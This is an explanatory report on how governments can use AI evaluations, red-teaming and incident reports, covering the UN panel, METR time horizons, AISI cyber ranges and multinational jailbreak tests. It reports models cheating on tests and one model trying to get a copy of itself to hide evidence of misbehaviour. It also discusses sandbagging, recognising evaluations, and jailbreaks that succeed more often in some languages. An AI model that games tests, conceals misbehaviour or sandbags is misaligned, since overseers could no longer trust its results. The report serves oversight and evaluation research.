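# Evaluations, red-teaming and incident reports as evidence for governments: what an international scientific panel on AI can contribute

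## The UN's scientific panel on AI and the evidence it works with

Governments learn about advanced AI from tests of models, from deliberate attempts to make those models fail, and from reports of things that went wrong once people used them. Much of this evidence comes from the few companies that build the models. Since 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has had the job of summarising this evidence for all member states. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts to assess existing research, so what the panel can tell governments depends on what other people have measured, recorded and published.

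A health ministry might have to decide whether clinics may use a chatbot built abroad when it cannot look inside the model, employs nobody who could test it, and knows only what the developer has told it about the developer's own tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 calls this an information asymmetry. Only developers can see into their systems, and they also largely design the safety tests that those systems have to pass. Some laws force disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Independent assessors check pharmaceutical and aeronautical products, but the report concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outside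 body verifies them.

According to the UN Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Most also have no leading developer on their own territory whom they could summon. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the total. Governments can hardly wait for their position to improve, since over a billion people already use conversational AI every week.

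Current models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A ministry in East Africa with excellent English test results therefore still does not know how a model will behave towards its own citizens.

### What the UN Panel may and may not do

The UN General Assembly established the UN Panel through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. A temporary group of advisers to the Secretary-General had earlier proposed a scientific panel, and member states took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

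Under the resolution, the UN Panel issues scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members therefore read and weigh what others have found. The resolution does not give them access to models or a right to demand documents from companies or states. They publish one report a year and may also issue thematic briefs, which are short reports on one urgent matter, whenever they think it necessary.

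The panel's work has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members could write, for instance, that countries record AI failures in ways too different to compare, but they could not instruct states to adopt a common reporting law. The UN Panel's *FAQ* says the body will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

The Assembly also confined the UN Panel to the non-military domain, so governments need other sources on what AI means for their armed forces. The boundary is not always clear, because many capabilities have both military and civilian uses. The members treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside their mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain, but they list the same kind of misuse by non-state actors among the questions on which they still lack good evidence.

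More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel through an open call in the autumn of 2025. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them the following February. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, both as candidates and throughout their term. In March 2026 they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

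UN officials provide the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work, and the findings do not need UN approval. The *Preliminary Report* describes its findings as a broad consensus, and none of the panel's 40 members is expected to endorse every statement. A single sentence that an official quotes from it may therefore not reflect the view of every member.

The panel works quickly. Its members first met on 3 March 2026, released the *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, and promised the first comprehensive report for 2027 in a press release that day. The first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September as an "advance unedited version". It deals with a breach of the company Hugging Face by AI agents under test at OpenAI. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) disputes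 this choice of subject. This speed leaves less time for review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts the yearly cycle with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments take six to seven years and are extensively reviewed, and adds that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. But a six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI, because an assessment begun in 2020 would have described models that nobody now uses.

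The UN Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. Resolution 79/325 created both the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel wrote the *Preliminary Report* for the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next annual report will inform the second, in New York in May 2027.

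The Dialogue has no regulatory powers, so the UN Panel's findings do not bind anyone at any stage. The two co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary. The co-chairs of the New York session will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, scheduled for 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the UN Panel's terms of reference continue, well before the current members' terms end.

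### Who tests, who collects, who summarises and who can compel

Several other international bodies handle the same evidence, and a government that confuses them will put its question to the wrong one.

The closest counterpart to the UN Panel is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio chairs it too. Like the Panel, it summarises research and does no testing of its own, but its scope is narrower. It concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them, while the UN Panel also covers subjects such as farming, schooling and jobs. The two are not independent sources. The UN Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its statement that assurance of safety depends on developers' goodwill, so a ministry that finds this statement in both documents still has only one source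 for it.

Government AI safety and security institutes test models together through an international network. They employ people who can run a model through a set of tasks and examine what it does, which neither of the summarising bodies is set up to do. The institutes mostly depend on developers agreeing to give them access, particularly before a model's release.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, maintains a public database of AI incidents. It has also written definitions that let people in different countries classify similar events the same way. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintains another incident database. Neither organisation has inspectors to establish what happened.

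The power to compel companies comes mainly from national and regional law, and the European Union is the clearest example. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which is separate from the UN Panel despite the similar name. These experts advise the European Commission's AI Office and can send it a formal alert when a general-purpose model appears to pose a serious risk across the Union. They cannot compel companies themselves, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines. Companies that place high-risk AI systems on the EU market will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities.

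No body has such powers worldwide. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Since he was asking only for talks to begin, a global duty to disclose still seems far off.

The UN Panel describes the existing international venues, including the institute network, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and names a platform at the United Nations as one promising way to keep the discussion going. As a UN body, the Panel has a stake in that question, but its description fits. Bodies that summarise evidence also depend on others to test models and collect incident reports. If no institute has tested a model in a given language, and no database holds a report from the places where people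 speak it, even the most careful summary can only record a gap.

### The basic terms

Officials in different countries also need to use terms in the same way, and they often do not. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres named common terminology and comparable assessments among the aims of the Barbados summit.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves within months, so a finding about "frontier models" is of little use without a date and the name of a model. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with tools and little supervision. An agent can delete a file or send a payment by mistake, while a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that somebody may or may not believe.

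An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Testers choose the tasks in advance and run the system on all of them, so they can calculate a rate, such as errors per hundred tasks. Red-teaming is a search for ways that a system fails or that people can misuse it. Red-teamers keep changing their approach until they find one or run out of time. Their work mostly proves that a certain failure is possible, with little indication of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

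Evaluations and red-teaming normally take place before anything has gone wrong. The OECD classifies real-world events involving AI as incidents or hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards include near misses, where the harm almost happened.

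A translation error can be a hazard or an incident, depending on whether it leads to harm. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides. If a patient read this on a nurse's tablet, and the nurse knew Tigrinya, noticed the patient's alarm and explained the mistake, the event would be a hazard and a near miss. It would be an incident if nobody noticed, the patient pulled out the drip and the infection spread.

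The software made the same error both times, and only the nurse was different. The number of incidents therefore depends as much on an AI system's surroundings as on the system itself. A country with well-staffed clinics may record few incidents even with very poor translation software, and such a record would not show that the software is safe to export.

A serious incident is one grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report it. Each law sets its own threshold, so a clinic might have to report the patient's infection to the authorities in one country but only keep a record of it in another.

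Through these bodies, governments receive the results of controlled tests, some run jointly by several countries' institutes, as well as red-team findings, incident databases, official incident reports and, occasionally, a full investigation of a single event. A ministry has to ask what each piece of evidence shows, and for whom. For example, a high score on a translation test in Spanish and French is useful to a hospital in Madrid but provides almost no useful evidence for a clinic whose patients speak Tigrinya.

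## Controlled tests of AI models

How useful a test result is to a clinic or a ministry depends on how the testers produced it. They choose the tasks, the software around the model, how much effort to put in and the scoring rules, and each choice can change the result.

### From a claim to a score

An evaluation starts with a claim specific enough to test. Testers can check whether a model can take over a corporate network without human help, but "This model is a danger to our companies" is too vague. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it examined a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

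The testers then need tasks. AISI uses short puzzles, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable computer system, and "ranges", which are simulated networks where an attack consists of many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. It tests the claim more directly than the puzzles do, because a real intruder also has to get through a series of steps.

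A language model only produces text, so testers also need a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to the simulated network, returns the output and stores what has happened so far. The harness also sets limits, such as AISI's maximum of 100 million tokens per run (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). AISI plots the steps each model completed against the tokens it used, so readers can see how far a model would have got with fewer tokens.

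Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, for example when the harness misreads the model's commands or the model runs out of tokens just before finishing. The American research organisation METR describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then score the model only on a separate, larger set. If they adjusted the harness on the scored tasks, the score would partly measure their adjustments. Elicitation matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because a criminal with months to spare may try harder than a tester with two weeks.

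A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next because its output is partly random. METR therefore runs every task six times, and AISI ran its network attack ten times. Software can score most runs, such as by checking whether a program works, but a model can satisfy the check without doing the task. METR looks for such runs by hand, by keyword search and with other language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones.

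The last step is to draw a conclusion about the world from the score. Mythos Preview took over AISI's whole simulated network in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to do so. But the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The result supports the claim that the model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network, but does not show whether it could break into a bank whose staff watch for intruders day and night.

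A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. To check this, a ministry can start by asking what else could have produced the score. A model may score well on a medical exam because it has medical knowledge or because it has seen the questions before. It may score badly on a puzzle game because it reasons poorly or because the software running the model deleted its notes.

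### What ten runs can show

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview and reported that it completed the 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as the first version. Ten runs are too few to conclude that the model had become twice as good at attacking networks.

Each version has a true success rate, which is the share of runs it would complete if AISI repeated the attack many thousands of times. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of this rate, just as ten tosses give only a rough idea of whether a coin is fair. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated experiments.

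The method has an exact version for small samples. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end of the interval is about 7 per cent, the success rate at which a model would achieve three or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is about 65 per cent, the rate at which it would achieve three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

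The two intervals overlap from 26 to 65 per cent, so both versions might have a true rate of 45 per cent, and the first might simply have been unlucky. Fisher's exact test compares the versions directly. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and if the versions were equally good, chance would split those successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time. Scientists usually want a figure below 5 per cent before they speak of a difference.

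More runs would make it easier to distinguish a real difference from chance. If one version had completed 12 of 40 runs and the other 24 of 40, chance alone would produce such a gap less than 2 per cent of the time. The intervals for their completion rates, about 17–47 and 43–75 per cent, would still overlap slightly, so officials should not treat overlap as proof that two models are equally good.

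AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed that range before. The testers would also learn more from counting steps than from counting finished runs. The first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the first range, so its seven failed runs still averaged roughly 18.

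OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. With so few runs, equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability. Readers also need to know which version of Mythos Preview a comparison uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, found that people had confused the two versions.

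The intervals reflect only the random variation between repeated runs on one network. Ten thousand runs on "The Last Ones" would give a very precise success rate for that network, but a hospital with different software would still not know how the model would perform on the hospital's network.

### METR's time horizon

Success rates on different tasks are hard to compare because one task may be much harder than another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

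METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and it estimates the length of the others. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the estimated chance of success is

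1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half, whatever the value of *b*. METR reads the 80 per cent horizon off the same curve. If *b* were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. The two figures are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. A model that improves only on very long tasks makes the curve flatter, and this can even lower its 80 per cent horizon.

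A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, not to how long a model can work without help. AI agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A model with this horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

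The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a list of common misreadings published that month, one of the original researchers wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). A 10 per cent difference between two models' horizons is well within this uncertainty, so it is not a sound basis for a ministry to choose between suppliers.

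Construct validity is another difficulty. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas most office work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of how the organisation does things. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Horizons also differ between fields. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer than for software tasks. METR's researcher put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

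A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many uses. A hospital would want something closer to 99 per cent from a system that calculates doses, but METR cannot measure a 99 per cent horizon. To do so, it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

The long-run trend is more reliable than the figure for any single model. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in measuring them barely change the doubling time. The trend can still be wrong if METR has systematically misjudged how long the longest tasks take, since people have completed few of them. METR is also running out of long tasks, and since May 2026 it has labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

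### When the method decides the result

A month later METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not produce a figure it trusted. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model obtained a hidden description of the expected answer instead of working the answer out.

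METR calculated three time horizons from the same model behaviour, changing only how it treated such runs. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

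Each of these treatments can be defended. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But the rule understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and an attacker does not care whether a program reached its goal by a permitted route. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

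The choice of harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the games, tested the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

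| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best results, published on the same day, were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These came from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is at maximum effort, where the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

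Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that only the older score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. This is still a very large improvement on 7.8 per cent, but much smaller than the one in the headlines.

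Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the Standard harness for deleting the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest part of a long game from its memory. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later pointed in the same direction.

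The better harness depends on what a government wants to know. The Standard harness suits comparisons of models from several developers, because all face the same conditions. To learn what people could do with a product, a government should look at results from a harness that resembles it. For dangerous abilities, the lower score alone could be badly misleading.

### Tests that are too easy or that models have seen

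The UN Panel lists six obstacles to testing: developers control most of the information, models may have memorised test answers, many tests have become too easy, models can deceive, models may notice that they are being tested, and AI agents are harder to test than chatbots.

Memorisation, which researchers call contamination, occurs when a model's training text includes test questions. The model can then answer correctly without being able to solve a similar problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which made some scores too high. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which made some scores too low.

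The usual response to contamination is to keep the questions secret. This makes memorisation less likely, but it may not keep a test useful for long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined saturation in 60 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together near the top that it can no longer separate them. By the study's measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four had secret questions, so this comparison is weak.

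Akhtar and colleagues' count also depends on their choice of method. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the expected noise to get a ratio, *R*, and then calculated a saturation index, exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculated the noise as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions.

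Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 95 and 91 per cent. With the reduced number of questions, 20, the index is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 400, it is below 0.01, which counts as very low. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

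Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and expert-written ones resisted saturation better than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend more and harder questions, regular updates and rules for retiring a test. They also want developers to publish the uncertainty of their scores, so that nobody mistakes noise for progress. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions. Forty-four were in English only, so countries whose citizens speak other languages have fewer tests to choose from.

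Saturation can also be good news. If a test is valid and every leading model passes it, the models may have mastered the task. A ministry can then compare them on price, privacy or performance in its own languages rather than on their scores.

The UN Panel reports that testers are moving from fixed questions to environments in which a model has to act, such as AISI's simulated networks. These environments suit tests of AI agents better but cost more. ARC Prize's tests of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each combination of harness and effort setting. Such environments still leave out much of what agents do at work. None of METR's tasks, for example, involves an extended exchange with a human. The UN Panel also warns that several agents acting together can create risks that tests of a single agent miss.

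### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The UN Panel cites Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) on this problem. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans 0.92. The result shows that models already had some ability to recognise tests in 2025, but those models are now more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to how well current models can do this.

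When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model do a substantial amount of reasoning about the test environment. METR did not measure how often this changed the model's behaviour, so the observation does not show that the results were wrong, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Evaluation awareness is more worrying when combined with deception. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this because someone has instructed it to or, as the UN Panel considers possible, without being instructed. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

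METR found these incidents reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes a clean test result hard for governments to interpret, since the model could either be safe or be good at hiding its behaviour.

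Testers therefore want to look inside the models. They can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is useful only if the text reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model to make this text look harmless, which could teach it to conceal its intentions. Researchers can also train a separate program to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than ordinary customers have.

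### What another country needs to know

According to the UN Panel, countries have no comparable standards for evaluations. A ministry that receives a foreign test report therefore has to check for itself whether the report contains enough information. It would need at least:

- the claim under test, and the languages and settings that the tasks cover
- the exact version of the model, the date, and whether its safeguards were switched on
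- the harness, with its tools, memory and budget, and the effort that went into elicitation
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, with intervals and the method behind them
- the scoring rules, the number of suspicious runs, and the results under other reasonable rules
- any signs that the model had seen the questions or recognised the test
- the information that the developer supplied, and who could change or block the report.

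Some testers already publish much of this. METR makes its analysis code and raw data available, and ARC Prize has promised to publish results from both harnesses with clear labels. AISI had already released its testing toolkit, Inspect, and announced in June 2026 that it was opening more of its evaluation software. Institutes elsewhere can therefore reuse these tools.

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited chain of thought, on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve METR's report. METR had accepted the same condition for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information and that no conclusion changed. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers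 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even an honest tester cannot publish everything. If METR released all its tasks, developers could train models on them, and a full account of a successful cyberattack could help criminals. Another country therefore has to trust the tester's description or run the unpublished tasks itself. Government institutes can run such tasks by sharing them in confidence and testing the same model together.

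## Joint tests by several countries' institutes

Suppose an institute in Singapore finds that a model responds safely to 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 75 per cent in Japanese. The model's safeguards may be weaker in Japanese, but the gap could also come from garbled translations, stricter grading of the Japanese answers, or the institute's software cutting off long answers. The institute can hardly tell these explanations apart on its own, because it chose the translator, the graders and the software.

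A second institute can change one part of the test at a time. If a Japanese institute runs the same prompts on its own computers and also gets 75 per cent, Singapore's software is probably not the cause. If Japanese graders regrade Singapore's answers and get 85 per cent, most of the gap came from the grading. This works only for the parts that the institutes handle separately, because two institutes that share a bad translation will get the same wrong figure.

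### The network and its agreements

UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the institute network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They came together in November 2024. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, they committed to aligning their AI safety research, testing and guidance, and to helping countries at all stages of development share the benefits of AI.

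The network has since narrowed its focus to the science of evaluation. On 8 December 2025 the UK's institute announced the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK also became the network's coordinator.

The members' published agreements concern methods. A notice from NIST, the American standards agency, titled *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, announced a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. The members then met in Seoul and issued a best-practice document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. Best practice is not binding, so the joint tests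 are a better guide to how far the institutes can work together.

### Three rounds of tests

By October 2026, the network had published reports on three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to work out what each institute had done.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
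| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for cybersecurity, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Three benchmarks | 699 prompts | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking puzzles |

In the pilot, the US institute ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The later exercises were larger and dealt more directly with safety. All the models named in the reports date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how safe current models are. The institutes were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in the results.

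### Safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the second exercise. The English prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards). The institutes translated them, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran both models in every language, and staff at the institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems to check whether the computing environment affected the results.

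On average, people accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Most were slightly worse, but the gap varied by subject. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. The average gap between French and English was only about one percentage point, although the French results were better on private information and worse on jailbreaking.

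Jailbreaking tests showed the clearest differences between languages. Japan's institute found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, compared with 33 and 23 per cent for the other model. The Korean institute examined 127 cases in which the models gave substantively different answers in Korean and English. Attacks succeeded only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. If the two languages were equally well protected, one would expect about 64 of each.

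The UN Panel's statement that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text is therefore incomplete. Adan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found more harmful output in such languages, and models did badly on jailbreaking in Kiswahili in the joint test. But they also did badly in Japanese and Korean, for which developers have far more text. For at least one model, people accepted only about half of the answers to jailbreaking prompts in each of these three languages.

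The scores may also make some languages look safer than they are. Many answers in Telugu passed because they had nothing to do with the question. In one French case, a model passed because it failed to decode a hidden question and so never answered it. A more capable model might understand the same prompts and answer harmfully, so scores could fall as models' language skills improve. One of the models also answered more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts in English, and those answers are of little use to a ministry that wants to know what its citizens will read in Telugu.

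### What translation does to a score

One English prompt asked a model to forge handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. Vij and colleagues report that the change in wording affected the model's response.

A model receives 100 harmful requests in English and refuses 80. Its safeguards are equally strong in a second language, but the translator has softened ten requests, as when "forge" became "copy". The model would have refused eight of these ten in their original wording. It now helps with all ten, so it refuses 72 requests instead of 80.

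Ten requests are harmful in the English original but seem harmless in translation, and the model answers them helpfully. A grader who reads only the translation passes 82 answers, while one who compares it with the original passes 72. To the first grader, the model seems slightly safer in the second language than in English, and to the other it seems less safe, although the safeguards are the same in both languages.

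An AI grader can also miss refusals. In Farsi, a blunt refusal may seem impolite, and the models often explained themselves before declining. The institutes' AI grader missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. It also missed a Kiswahili answer that opened with a refusal, "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). In the invented test, if an AI grader misses a quarter of the 72 refusals and only a recognised refusal counts as a pass, the score falls to 54.

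The same grading rule can also apply differently in different countries. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, tested a rule against helping people infringe copyright. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping a Canadian reader copy it was no longer an infringement. The French and English graders also disagreed over nearly identical answers, because only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

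Vij and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the differences between verdicts in English and in other languages came from differences in the answers, not from the graders' judgement. This supports the reliability of the graders but not of the translations, since a prompt softened in translation also produces a different answer. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. Adapted prompts better show a ministry how a model behaves in its own country, but they make scores harder to compare between countries.

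### People and AI models as graders

The institutes wanted to know whether an AI grader could replace human graders, who are slow and expensive. In the second exercise, the graders' labels recorded whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The AI grader's labels differed from the human ones in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages: 18.9 per cent for Japanese, 15.0 for Telugu, 10.6 for Mandarin, 8.9 for Farsi, 8.3 for French and 6.7 for Korean.

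An overall rate like this can hide the most serious mistakes. Japan's institute published a full comparison of human and AI grades for 400 Japanese answers from each model. People found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the AI grader caught 41 of them. People rejected 30 of the second model's answers, and the AI grader caught only 11. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted.

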